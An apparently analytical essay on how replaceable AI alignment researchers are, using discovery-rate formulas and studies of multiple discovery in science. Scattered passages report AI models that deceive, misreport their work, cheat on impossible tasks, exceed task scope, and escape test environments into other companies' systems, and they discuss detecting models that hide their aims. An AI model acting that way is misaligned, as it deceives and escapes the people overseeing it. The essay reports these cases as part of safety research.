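That doesn't make the person's job hard to fill. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a fellow drops out, the organisers can call the next person on the list, who may be nearly as good. A count of present alignment researchers leaves out most of these applicants, although some would become alignment researchers as soon as a place opened. The result is lost only if the replacement works on something else, which is quite likely if the question was the first fellow's own idea.

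A neglected question is not always a good choice, either. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that extra money does more in a neglected area. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns might increase at very small scales. A researcher working alone has nobody to catch mistakes or suggest a different approach, and so may have a lower rate than they would in a group of ten. In the formula above, a low λ makes someone hard to replace, but that is worth little if r is also low.

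Discoveries that nobody else is close to making can also go unused. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone took notice until other scientists reached the same laws independently around 1900. Biology probably gained little from his head start. In the 1940s Barbara McClintock inferred from crosses of maize plants that some genes change position, and most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. She could carry on because the Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post that did not depend on her colleagues' approval. An alignment researcher with similar backing might also be right decades early, but for the result to be used, a developer would have to believe it before releasing the model it concerns.

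## The case for counting capabilities researchers as well

An AI model that ignores instructions, invents results or leaks a customer's data is hard to sell. People who build products from AI models therefore run into alignment problems whether or not alignment interests them, and they have a reason to solve the ones that cost money. They also outnumber alignment researchers. If each of the 30,000 or so people who publish at leading conferences were as likely to find a result as each of 1,000 alignment researchers, the larger group would make about 97% of the expected discoveries.

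The more popular view is that capabilities researchers would find the alignment results that products need. This is milder than the view that all researchers are equally likely to discover an alignment result. Probably nobody believes that someone who compresses models to fit on phones has the same chance as someone who has studied deceptive models for years.

### Alignment as product work

The argument is clearest for agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. An office that gives an agent access to its accounts cares much more about whether it follows instructions than whether it is pleasant to talk to. Some people think alignment is now the main obstacle to selling agents. Companies could also earn more by making their models cheaper or more capable, but thousands of people have worked on that for years, and the easy improvements are mostly gone. Companies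 may therefore turn to alignment for the same reason altruists do, which is that fewer people have worked on it.

Lab leaders often talk this way. When an interviewer asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whether safety and revenue were in tension, she answered, "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, 2026). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told investors that Anthropic had chosen business customers because that choice was "synergistic" with safety (Gomez, *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety "an engineering problem" (ITPro, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, 2026).

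These are sales pitches, and "safety" in them covers security and misuse as well as alignment. Daniela Amodei also admitted that making customers wait for a model is uncomfortable. Days after the investor event, her brother promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure, which would be unnecessary if business always pushed towards safety. He added that the hardest safety work was still ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure*.

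A cancelled launch is better evidence because the company gives something up. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back. Anyone at OpenAI who can fix those faults would unblock a major product, whichever team they belong to.

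People outside machine learning may also have useful ideas. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that market forces will drive most work on controlling AI, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Its suggested control methods come partly from cybersecurity, where engineers give each program only the access its task requires, and partly from the design of machinery that stops safely when it fails. Even a count that included capabilities researchers would miss a security engineer who adapted one of these methods to AI agents.

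Critics have noticed the same overlap. An essayist in Reboot complained that so-called alignment research was really solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". If so, product teams could replace many alignment researchers fairly easily. Some people in the alignment community have wondered whether to leave RLHF to capabilities researchers, who need it for their products anyway, and work only on problems it will not solve.

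Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an alignment researcher. *PSA*, a forum post about how few researchers work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, mostly left out those who make current models behave well. Others replied that these staff learn a lot about honesty and supervision that should carry over to stronger models. If they are counted as alignment researchers, the narrow count is larger, and adding everyone else in the company changes it less.

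One reply also said that this work often goes unpublished. If a capabilities researcher finds an alignment result inside one company, people elsewhere may not learn of it, so replaceability may be high within that company but low across the industry.

### Why replaceability rises over time

A researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 later defended that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued in part that RLHF would matter more to revenue over time, and that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it. An event is overdetermined when it would still happen if any one of its causes were removed.

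By his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training a model on people's judgements was impractical because each judgement costs money. They weren't interested in what might go wrong with the method once it worked. He thought others would have taken it up later, when it mattered commercially. On this view, the early work was valuable because it let people start sooner on the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved.

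Growing commercial interest raises the rate of discovery gradually, where the earlier example had a sudden jump. Suppose that everyone else's total rate starts at λ₀ and grows continuously at a rate g per year. The chance that somebody finds the result within T years is then

1 − exp(−λ₀(exp(gT) − 1)/g).

If the rate of discovery starts at 0.03 per year and doubles every two years as the method becomes more profitable (g is about 0.35), the chance of discovery is 33% within five years and 93% within ten, compared with 14% and 26% at a constant rate. Someone who finds the result at the start brings it forward by about six years on average, compared with less than a year and a half for someone who finds it in the eighth year.

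The doubling time is invented, and for some results the rate may not rise at all. But the example shows how someone can be hard to replace when they start a line of work and easy to replace once it is fashionable, even if the number of capabilities researchers never changes.

The same researcher expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when people have systems much closer to posing a risk. Until then, they can't watch a model do things like hide its aims, or study how it happens. If he is right, most alignment results will appear when companies are also paying close attention. But his claim is about when people will do the work, and alignment researchers could still do most of it, using the better models they will have by then.

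### The same result or a substitute

People who say that capabilities researchers would have found RLHF anyway may mean that someone would have found the same method, that someone would have found another method that worked as well, or that one of these methods would have arrived before developers needed it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The RLHF researcher mostly defended the claim about substitutes. He thought that if nobody had adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder alternatives worked just as well. The obvious alternative is to train the model to imitate good answers written by people. He thought this worked nearly as well for the products of the time, but others strongly disagreed.

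Imitation is a good substitute for some jobs, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, where a company can pay people to write examples. It is less useful when people can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, which becomes common as models improve. Several later proposals for supervising very capable models also need a model that learns from a judge who can give only limited feedback. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who won. With only imitation to build on, researchers would have had to develop a way to learn from such feedback before they could try these proposals.

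A result can be replaceable mainly because others would find a substitute for it. Suppose others would find the same method at a rate of 0.03 per year and an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.2 per year. The chance that they find the same method within three years is 9%, but the chance that they find either is 50%. Anyone who argues from the number of product engineers is usually counting substitutes too, and so has to show that the substitutes are adequate.

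Some substitutes for alignment don't change the model. An agent with no access to payroll data cannot leak it, however badly aligned the agent is, and that may be all the company needs. But the restriction works only while the agent cannot get around it. In 2026, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their testing environments and broke into other companies' systems, according to ITPro. Restrictions that are adequate for a weak model may therefore not substitute for alignment in a stronger one.

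### Will a fix for visible failures work on hidden ones?

Product teams fix the problems they can see. RLHF works well for current models, but as Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, it probably won't scale to superhuman ones, because people can't reliably judge what those models do. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of deciding whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions, a question that has a true answer nobody readily knows. For now a company can pay people to give their best judgement, but eventually that will stop working.

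Some recent evidence favours the optimists. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives its author's impression that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, although the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* goes further and argues that each release seems to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and that present tools will probably be enough. A commenter replied that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible tasks 35% of the time, even when it was told to report that a task was impossible.

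The most specific forecast is in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Its author often found that models oversold their work, skipped the hard parts and claimed to have finished. For tasks about as hard to check as his own, he gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the answer.

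His experience is mostly with Anthropic's models, which he uses on unusually long and difficult tasks, so an ordinary customer may see much less of this. But his explanation would apply to any company. Training rewards whatever the grader approves of, so a model can learn to produce work that only looks good when the grader cannot tell the difference. A company then picks the training process whose models behave best in use, which can favour models that cheat only where nobody will notice. Ordinary product work could therefore remove the visible failures and leave the hidden ones even harder to find.

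One reply is that AI companies also use their own models for capabilities research. Much of that research is hard to check, and a model that takes hidden shortcuts wastes the researchers' time. These researchers therefore have a reason to look for hidden failures and the expertise to recognise some of them. Redwood Research's author accepts that the problem presumably gets in the way of capabilities research, but doubts that a fix made for commercial reasons would carry over to safety research, where it takes longer to learn that something went wrong.

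Another reply is that dangerous failures will probably appear in milder forms first. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally as the models improve. Capabilities researchers are good at this kind of trial and error. In the discussion under *PSA*, one commenter argued that developers had built very capable models this way, with only a narrow understanding of how they worked, so alignment would probably come from narrow questions too. Another commenter countered with general relativity, which Einstein worked out mostly from theory.

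I find the history less important than whether anyone survives the errors.

Trial and error works when people notice a failure and can recover from it. If a model hid its aims until it had real power, people might be able to do neither. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, says that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

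The most ambitious reply is that capabilities researchers need only solve the part of alignment that people can check. If companies align their models on tasks that people can check, those models can help align AI on tasks that people can't. According to *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, OpenAI's alignment team mainly planned to delegate alignment work in this way, and Anthropic planned to do so to some extent. The comment adds that anyone who expects this to succeed should place less value on much current alignment research, since AI systems would soon make it obsolete. Capabilities researchers would then contribute both by aligning the assistants on ordinary work and by making them good enough to do research.

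But the assistants would have to do careful, honest work on open-ended questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, and the Redwood Research author found that current models are worst at this kind of work. People would also need enough prior practice at alignment research to recognise when an assistant had done it well, and product work does not obviously provide that practice.

Failures can persist even when customers notice them and companies want them fixed. Researchers in universities and companies have spent more than a decade on adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour sound when somebody is trying to trick it, and the problem remains open. According to *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the safety group FAR AI found that larger models were not consistently harder to trick unless developers trained them specifically for safety.

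Progress at the labs is also hard to credit to capabilities researchers, because those labs employ alignment researchers too. One person who thinks alignment is on track told Anthropic's staff that their work was a good part of the reason, and that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit.

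## Weighting each group by its rate of discovery

The narrow count gives capabilities researchers a weight of zero, and the full count gives them a weight of one. The weighted count requires estimating their weight for each result, which is harder than counting researchers.

### The formula

With two groups, the total rate of discovery is

total rate = r × (Na + w × Nc).

Here r is the rate at which one alignment researcher discovers the result, Na and Nc are the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers, and w is a capabilities researcher's rate as a fraction of r. The part in brackets is the number of alignment equivalents, where one equivalent is one alignment researcher's contribution.

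The brackets can hold any number of groups, each with its own headcount and weight. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 capabilities researchers work at the labs that train leading models and have a weight of 10%, while the other 49,000 have a weight of 0.1%. The lab researchers add 100 alignment equivalents and everyone else adds 49. Two per cent of the researchers therefore account for two-thirds of the combined rate, so a large error in counting the rest would have little effect on the total.

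Strictly, the sum should leave out the discoverer, because replaceability depends on everyone else. Leaving out one person in 600 makes almost no difference, but leaving out a team of thirty would matter if they were the only people working on the question.

### Incentive, attention and skill

One way to estimate w is to break it into factors:

w = incentive × attention × skill.

Attention is the chance that a person knows of the question and has it in mind. Incentive is the chance that someone who knows of it will spend working time on it, whether for money, career or curiosity. Skill is that person's rate of success while working on it. Each is then divided by the same quantity for alignment researchers. If 20% of capabilities researchers know of a question and 80% of alignment researchers do, the attention ratio is 0.25. With an incentive ratio of 0.2 and a skill ratio of 0.5, the weight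 is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

Because the factors are ratios, they can be above one. Most alignment researchers work outside the companies that run the largest training jobs, so an engineer who runs such jobs every day may have a skill factor of two or three for a result that depends on them. But the factors are multiplied, so a brilliant engineer who has never heard of the question adds almost nothing. The product also leaves out accidental discoveries. Osamu Shimomura would have had an attention factor of zero for the problem of labelling proteins inside living cells, but the glowing jellyfish protein he isolated was later used to do it.

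Multiplying the three factors is safe for a single person, because each step follows from the one before. For a group, the product of the three averages equals the average weight only if the factors are independent, meaning that people with a strong incentive are no more likely than anyone else to know the question or have the skill.

Suppose that all alignment researchers have the incentive and the skill and know the question, while only a tenth of capabilities researchers meet each condition. If the conditions are unrelated, one capabilities researcher in a thousand meets all three, and w is 0.1%. If the same tenth meets all three, w is 10%. The same three averages can therefore give weights that differ by a factor of a hundred.

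The truth is probably somewhere between. People read about problems they care about and get better at whatever they work on, which pushes the weight up. But the most skilled engineers may also be paid the most to work on something else, which would push it down. The factors also change together over time. If a company can't launch a product until somebody fixes a fault, its engineers will read about the fault and learn how to work on it, so tripling the incentive may more than triple w.

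It is also easy to count career incentives twice. An estimate of attention based on the number of papers on a topic already includes much of their effect, because people tend to write about what helps their careers.

### How often scientists beat each other to a result

Nobody has measured r for an alignment result. The nearest substitute is how often scientists in other fields beat one another to a result, which was about 2.5% per project in the 1966 survey of 1,947 academics and 2.9% per protein in structural biology.

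The sociologist Warren Hagstrom ran that survey and published it as *Competition in Science* (1974). By Clancy's account, 63% of the respondents had lost at least one race, and 16% had lost more than one. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one race. That seems like a lot for people who were mostly in mid-career. If they had each done 20 projects, the rate would have to be nearly 5%. Alternatively, some of them may have counted near misses as lost races.

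The protein figure came from an early version of Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). The shared protein database keeps each finished model secret until publication. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team uploaded a model of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's model became public. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 (5%) were in a race, and about 3% lost one.

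They also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, nine times the rate in the database. Only 9% of the scientists they emailed replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But Hagstrom's respondents seem to show a similar gap. About a third were concerned about losing the race they were in, while only 1.2% had already lost it. Researchers asked whether a rival was close behind will therefore probably say yes too often.

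The 3% covers only the two to six months that usually pass between a model's upload and its public release, because a project counts as beaten only if a rival's model comes out in that window. If the window averages four months, 3% per window is nearly 9% a year. At that rate, the chance that nobody else finds a structure within twenty years is 16%. Clancy got 54–67% by treating 2–3% as a yearly rate.

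The higher rate is probably too high for the long run. When a new technique makes a protein solvable, several teams may start at once and finish within months of each other, and the rate would be lower a few years later. Still, the gap between 16% and 54% shows how much the answer depends on how a count of races is converted into a rate per year.

Estimates from other fields are lower. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical terms that were new to the field and that later papers used. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 197 of 3,488 cases (5.6%). Clancy lowers this to 2–3% because sometimes one author wrote both papers. Bikard (2020) found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, about 0.03% of the literature. His method needs several citations and the full text of the citing papers,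 so it misses many pairs.

Patents provide evidence over a longer period, because examiners record why they reject an application. Examiners later cited about 14% of a large sample of American patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many of those applications overlapped only partly with the older patent. Clancy estimates that people reinvented at most 8% of patents over a decade, or 0.8% a year, though this omits inventors who searched the records, found the older patent and gave up.

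Separation lowers the rate of discovery further. When the First World War split European science, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% as a share of the total. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), whose work Clancy describes, compared paper titles from the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. Both sides had able scientists, but they drifted towards different questions once they stopped reading each other's work. Alignment and capabilities researchers are much less isolated because they attend the same conferences, but a subfield with its own forums and vocabulary could drift in the same way.

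### Important results have more finders

The averages combine ordinary and important results, which differ greatly. In structural biology, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using only information that scientists had before they began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More groups worked on the promising proteins, and the most popular one drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median. Papers from races also received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers.

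Hill and Stein's related article, *Race to the Bottom*, models why this happens. Projects with the highest potential attract the most entrants, who rush for fear that someone else will finish first. The model predicts that these projects will produce the lowest-quality work. If that applies to alignment, a popular question could have many potential discoverers and still get a hurried answer that someone has to redo.

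Hagstrom's survey and the patent records also link importance to duplicate discovery. Highly cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, and valuable patents were more likely to block a later application. Clancy concludes that central ideas have plenty of backup discoverers but peripheral ones do not. He thinks the fragile ideas are those that unexpectedly turn out to matter, because few people try to find them.

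That distinction may be the most useful thing these studies offer for alignment. A high r requires people to see in advance that a result will be important to them. A structural biologist wants citations, and an engineer at an AI company wants a product that works. If a question seems important only to people who worry about deceptive models, few others will work on it, even if much depends on the answer.

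### Whose rate the studies measured

The 3% a year from these studies already includes every rival who could have won, so treating it as the alignment researchers' rate and adding the capabilities researchers on top would count some rivals twice. Hill and Stein count anyone who uploads the same protein, including the roughly 15% of teams from companies and non-profit laboratories, and Hagstrom's respondents could have lost to anyone.

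If 3% is the rate for everyone together, adding more people to the count cannot raise it. The weight only affects how the 3% is divided between the groups. If capabilities researchers and alignment researchers contribute equally, the chance of discovery within ten years is still 26%, but alignment researchers alone would supply half of the rate and a 14% chance. With a base rate like this, anyone using the narrow count mistakenly credits alignment researchers with discoveries that other people would have made.

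The rate may also not transfer between fields of different sizes. A field with ten times as many people usually has many more questions too, so the number of people on each question may grow slowly or not at all. That might be why fields as different as mathematics and structural biology give such similar figures. If so, 3% is a more trustworthy guess for the total rate on a typical alignment question than any guess based on one person's r.

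### A worked example

This example uses illustrative figures of 600 alignment researchers, close to the number on the 2025 list, and 50,000 capabilities researchers, which is between the number who get a paper into a leading conference and the popular figure of 100,000. It assumes that the alignment researchers' combined rate of discovery is 0.03 a year, with no contribution from other groups. One alignment researcher's rate is then 0.00005, or a chance of one in 20,000 each year.

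| Weight of a capabilities researcher | Alignment equivalents they add | Total rate per year | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 9% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.033 | 9% | 28% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 0.036 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.2% | 600 | 0.060 | 16% | 45% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.280 | 57% | 94% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 2.530 | over 99% | over 99% |

The two groups contribute equally when w is 1.2%. This break-even weight is Na divided by Nc, the inverse of the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers. It is 3% at a ratio of 33 to 1, a third of 1% at Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1, and 9% inside the large labs, where the ratio is about 11 to 1. Someone who thinks capabilities researchers would make most alignment discoveries therefore needs to believe only that each is a few per cent as likely to succeed as an alignment researcher.

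If the weight w is below about 0.25%, the narrow count is nearly right, because 50,000 people change the ten-year chance by only a few percentage points. At 10%, they account for most of that chance. The answer depends on whether w is nearer 0.1% or 10%, and few people could say which with any confidence.

The headcount affects the estimate less than w does. With w at 1%, cutting the number of capabilities researchers to 30,000 gives a ten-year chance of 36%, and doubling it to 100,000 gives 55%. Moving w across its plausible range, from 0.1% to 10%, raises the chance from 28% to 94%. Someone who gives equal odds to 0.1% and 10% should put the chance at 61%, the average of 28% and 94%, and would do better to learn more about w for the result in question than to keep improving the headcount.

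### A result that sells and one that does not

Each alignment result needs its own w, because the factors differ so much between results. For example, customers would notice the improvement from a method that keeps an AI agent within the scope of its task, and companies have delayed products for lack of such a method. If the incentive is 0.5, the attention 0.5 and the skill 0.4, then w is 10%, which gives a 57% chance of discovery within three years and a 94% chance within ten.

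For a method for detecting whether a model hides its aims from the people testing it, skill stays at 0.4, since much of the engineering would be similar, but incentive and attention fall to 0.05 each. The weight drops to 0.1%, and the chances are 9% and 28%. Alignment researchers supply 92% of the total rate for this method, compared with 11% for the one that keeps agents in scope.

A newcomer's contribution also depends on the chance that nobody else will find the result in time. Over ten years, that chance is 72% for detecting hidden aims and 6% for keeping agents in scope, so a newcomer with the same personal rate of discovery on both problems contributes about twelve times as much by working on hidden aims.

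The weight for hidden aims may be too low, though, because incentive and attention are probably not independent. The capabilities researchers who care whether models hide their aims are the ones who read about it. If the same 5% account for both factors, the weight is 2% and the ten-year chance is 55%. A small minority of a very large field can double the estimate, and field-wide averages would not reveal that minority.

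If alignment researchers leave the question of agents' scope to the companies because the companies are sure to work on it, the alignment researchers' average rate of discovery on that question falls. Capabilities researchers are weighted relative to that rate, so their weight rises even though they have done nothing differently.

### Finders in clusters

Every figure in the worked example depends on the assumption that potential discoverers succeed or fail independently of each other, but researchers share tools, supervisors and conversations. Even in structural biology, where rival teams keep their work secret, the average project has about seven authors, who do not work independently.

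Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, suggests that an "unlocking idea" often comes before several people independently make the same discovery. For example, three independent proofs of one theorem about Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic structure, appeared around 2003, and all three relied on a 70-page classification from 1987. The chance that any of the three would succeed must have been very small before that classification existed, and it was high for all of them afterwards.

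A result's usefulness can also lead people to discover it. Camille Jordan's 1870 treatise contained most of a theorem about groups of permutations, but mathematicians overlooked it. Nobody rediscovered the result until 1979, when Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved the theorem. Whitty reports a colleague's guess that mathematicians hadn't pursued the result because it had little use until another great project in algebra was nearing completion.

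Specialised methods have the opposite effect, according to Whitty. A 1977 conjecture about colouring graphs was not proved until 1998, using methods that only a small and well-connected group had mastered. He thinks it very unlikely that somebody else would have proved it at the same time. Many alignment results may need something comparable, such as access to a frontier model's training, which would leave most of the 50,000 with a skill of nearly zero.

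Outsiders sometimes make discoveries. Johannes Kepler classified the regular-looking tilings of the plane in 1619, and at least three people later repeated the classification, including an Italian entomologist in 1907. A weighted count of people likely to classify tilings would rightly have given each entomologist a weight close to nothing, but there have been many entomologists, so the chance that at least one would do it was higher than the chance for any one of them.

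### Evidence for the long tail

If researchers worked independently and all results were equally easy to find, the number of finders per result would follow a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail in citation data, protein data and two historical lists. Their citation evidence depends on how they decided that two papers made the same discovery.

They measured displacement with the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing its references. They then grouped high-scoring papers that shared the same most-cited reference. By this rule, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made the same discovery in the 1930s, because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Watson and Crick made the same discovery as Franklin and Gosling, because both pairs replaced Pauling and Corey's mistaken model of DNA.

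To support the rule, Li and colleagues checked whether a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field. They did in 62% of cases, compared with 1.5% for randomly paired papers. This is limited support, because the fields are as broad as molecular biology, which contains thousands of separate discoveries, and 38% of the pairs were not even in the same field. The rule also doesn't require the finders to have worked independently. Watson, for example, had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

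The index can also miss true multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that one citation between papers reporting the same discovery can sharply lower their scores. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle on the same day, and their papers cited each other. Those citations dropped one paper's score from 0.80, in the top 1%, to −0.64, at the very bottom. A rule that keeps only high scores would exclude this paper, although hardly anyone disputes that the teams made the same discovery.

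Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the whole citation network, so that papers which later authors use in similar ways end up close together, and then paired the closest physics papers from the same year. They checked by hand the 80 most prominent paired papers, those with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were cases of independent discovery, 30 were cases where the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, and 16 were neither.

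People disagree about independence even when they examine each case closely. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys the mathematics of systems near a tipping point, such as a magnet about to lose its magnetism, which researchers in many fields developed separately. It counts between six and twelve convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence. Even in one of its clearer cases, from neuroscience, the discoverers had cited a physicist who worked on the same ideas.

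### What clustering does to the estimate

Suppose that an average of three other people would find some result by a deadline if everyone kept working without hearing of one another's success. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance that nobody else finds it is exp(−3), or about 5%, so the result looks very likely to turn up.

Now suppose the average is still three finders per result, but some results are easy or fashionable and would have a dozen, while others would have none. If the expected number of finders varies across results according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, the number of finders follows a negative binomial distribution. Library researchers see the same pattern in book loans. *Urquhart's Law*, a study of library use, treats the negative binomial as the key member of the family of distributions that best describes borrowing.

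With an average of m finders, the chance of none is

(1 + m/k)^(−k),

where k is the shape, and a smaller k means a more uneven spread. With m = 3 and k = 0.5, the chance is 7^(−0.5), or 38%. With k = 2 it is 16%, and as k grows the formula returns to the Poisson's 5%. Nobody has estimated k for alignment results, so 0.5 only illustrates a strongly uneven field.

Applying this shape to the worked example lowers every estimate, most of all at weights around 10%, where the chance of discovery within ten years falls from 94% to 61%. At a weight of 0.1%, it falls only from 28% to 22%. Even if every capabilities researcher counts fully, there is a 14% chance that nobody finds the result in ten years, because adding thousands of people helps little if they all neglect the question for the same reason.

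These figures also depend on why results differ. If some results are harder than others for everybody, one person's success is evidence that the result was fairly easy, which makes a large number of other finders more likely. With the same average and shape as before, the chance that nobody else would find that result drops from 38% to about 5%, and the clustering no longer helps the case for the discoverer.

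But if results differ because other people ignore some of them, the discoverer's success is weak evidence of how many others were looking, and the 38% figure still holds. Someone who worked out how to detect hidden aims may have succeeded because nobody else tried. For the same reason, someone who solved a famous, difficult problem before many rivals was probably not far ahead of them.

### Results that nobody found

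The argument over the right distribution is old. Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, held that every discovery is potentially a multiple and that discoveries with a single finder are the ones that need explaining. In 1978 Dean Keith Simonton looked more closely at how well the Poisson distribution fitted the historical record, and in 1983 Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed their own model. Simonton's *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986) then analysed their model. Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, one of the two historical lists that Li and colleagues used, took a decade of searching by hand.

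None of these lists include results that nobody found, because a list of discoveries covers only results with at least one finder and a list of multiples only those with at least two. Estimating replaceability requires the chance that a result has no finders, so researchers have to infer that chance from how the number of finders varies among the results that were found.

The inference depends heavily on the distribution assumed for the number of finders per result. Suppose a list contains a third as many discoveries with three finders as with two. Under a Poisson distribution, the average result has one finder, and 37% of possible results have none. Under a negative binomial distribution with a shape of 0.5, the average is a third of a finder, and 77% have none. Both distributions give the same ratio of triples to doubles. They differ on results with four or more finders, but the lists contain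 few of these, and historians are most likely to have missed a finder there.

A list of alignment multiples would also be incomplete, because companies do not publish everything they learn. Some results that seem to have one discoverer may have had several.

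## Whether commercial incentives lead capabilities researchers to alignment results

Nearly everyone agrees that some alignment results are worth money to AI companies. People disagree about how much of alignment this covers and how early the results become profitable. Capabilities researchers deserve a large weight as potential discoverers of most alignment results if those results become profitable before dangerous models arrive. They deserve a small weight if only the visible part of alignment is profitable, or if the rest becomes profitable only after a disaster.

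Four numbers give a rough idea of what a fix is worth to a company. Let p be the company's estimate of the yearly chance of some failure, L the total loss if it happens, s the share of that loss that the company would bear, and f the fraction of the chance that the fix removes. The fix is then worth

p × f × s × L

a year. If the loss is $1 billion, the chance is 10%, the fix halves it and the company bears the whole loss, the fix is worth $50 million a year, enough to pay for a large team. If outsiders bear 90% of the loss, it is worth $5 million. If the company also puts the chance at 1%, because nobody has seen the failure yet, it is worth $500,000, which might pay for one engineer.

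These figures are invented, but they show that an important result can be worth little to a company if the harm falls on other people or if nobody has seen it. A public failure raises p, and a law or lawsuit raises s.

### How far rewards move scientists

Structural biologists, whose shared protein database was the source of the earlier estimates of how often scientists beat each other to a result, do favor promising projects. Hill and Stein found that proteins in the top tenth for predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or about 60%, more likely to be in a race between teams than those in the bottom tenth. If the same 60% applied to a discovery rate of 3% a year, the chance of discovery within ten years would rise from 26% to 38%. That increase is modest compared with the hundredfold range of plausible weights for capabilities researchers.

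Teams also did worse work on the promising proteins, finishing more than two months sooner and producing models that fitted the experimental data less well, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Promising proteins might be harder to model, so Hill and Stein looked separately at structural genomics groups, which the American government funds to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. In these groups, the link between promise and poor quality was weaker, which suggests that racing was the cause. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive also said they would work faster and make fewer checks.

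Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality, but they generally had to run a new experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. If an AI company rushed out an alignment method after an embarrassing failure, other people might rely on the method before anyone redid the work.

Scientists lose less than they fear when another team publishes first. In Hill and Stein's data, the team that came second received 21% fewer citations, so it kept most of the reward. Crowded questions therefore remain worth working on, and researchers have less reason to move to neglected ones.

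Money can also pull scientists towards a topic, but not far. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes runs competitions that set aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the applications to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change topic. He looked at who applied, how much money was on offer, and how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the competition's aims. He found that even a small change of topic took a lot of money.

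His own summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, a shift that is common in the data. That is far more than any common NIH grant provides. A draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) used a different unit and estimated that a small change would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds. Scientists who won these targeted grants wrote more on the chosen topic than equally good applicants who lost, but the difference faded after four to five years.

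Scientists' past work affected whether they applied for a grant far more than the size of the grant did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to the topic affected applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. If machine learning works the same way, commercial rewards will mostly draw people to alignment questions that resemble their current work. For example, training reward models for a chatbot is much closer to improving RLHF than to agent foundations.

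Moving researchers to new topics is probably cheaper in machine learning than it was for the scientists Myers studied, who choose their own projects and have spent years training for them. An AI company can quickly reassign an engineer to a different project that uses the same code and computers. The main drawback for the company is delayed products, which may still be a large loss.

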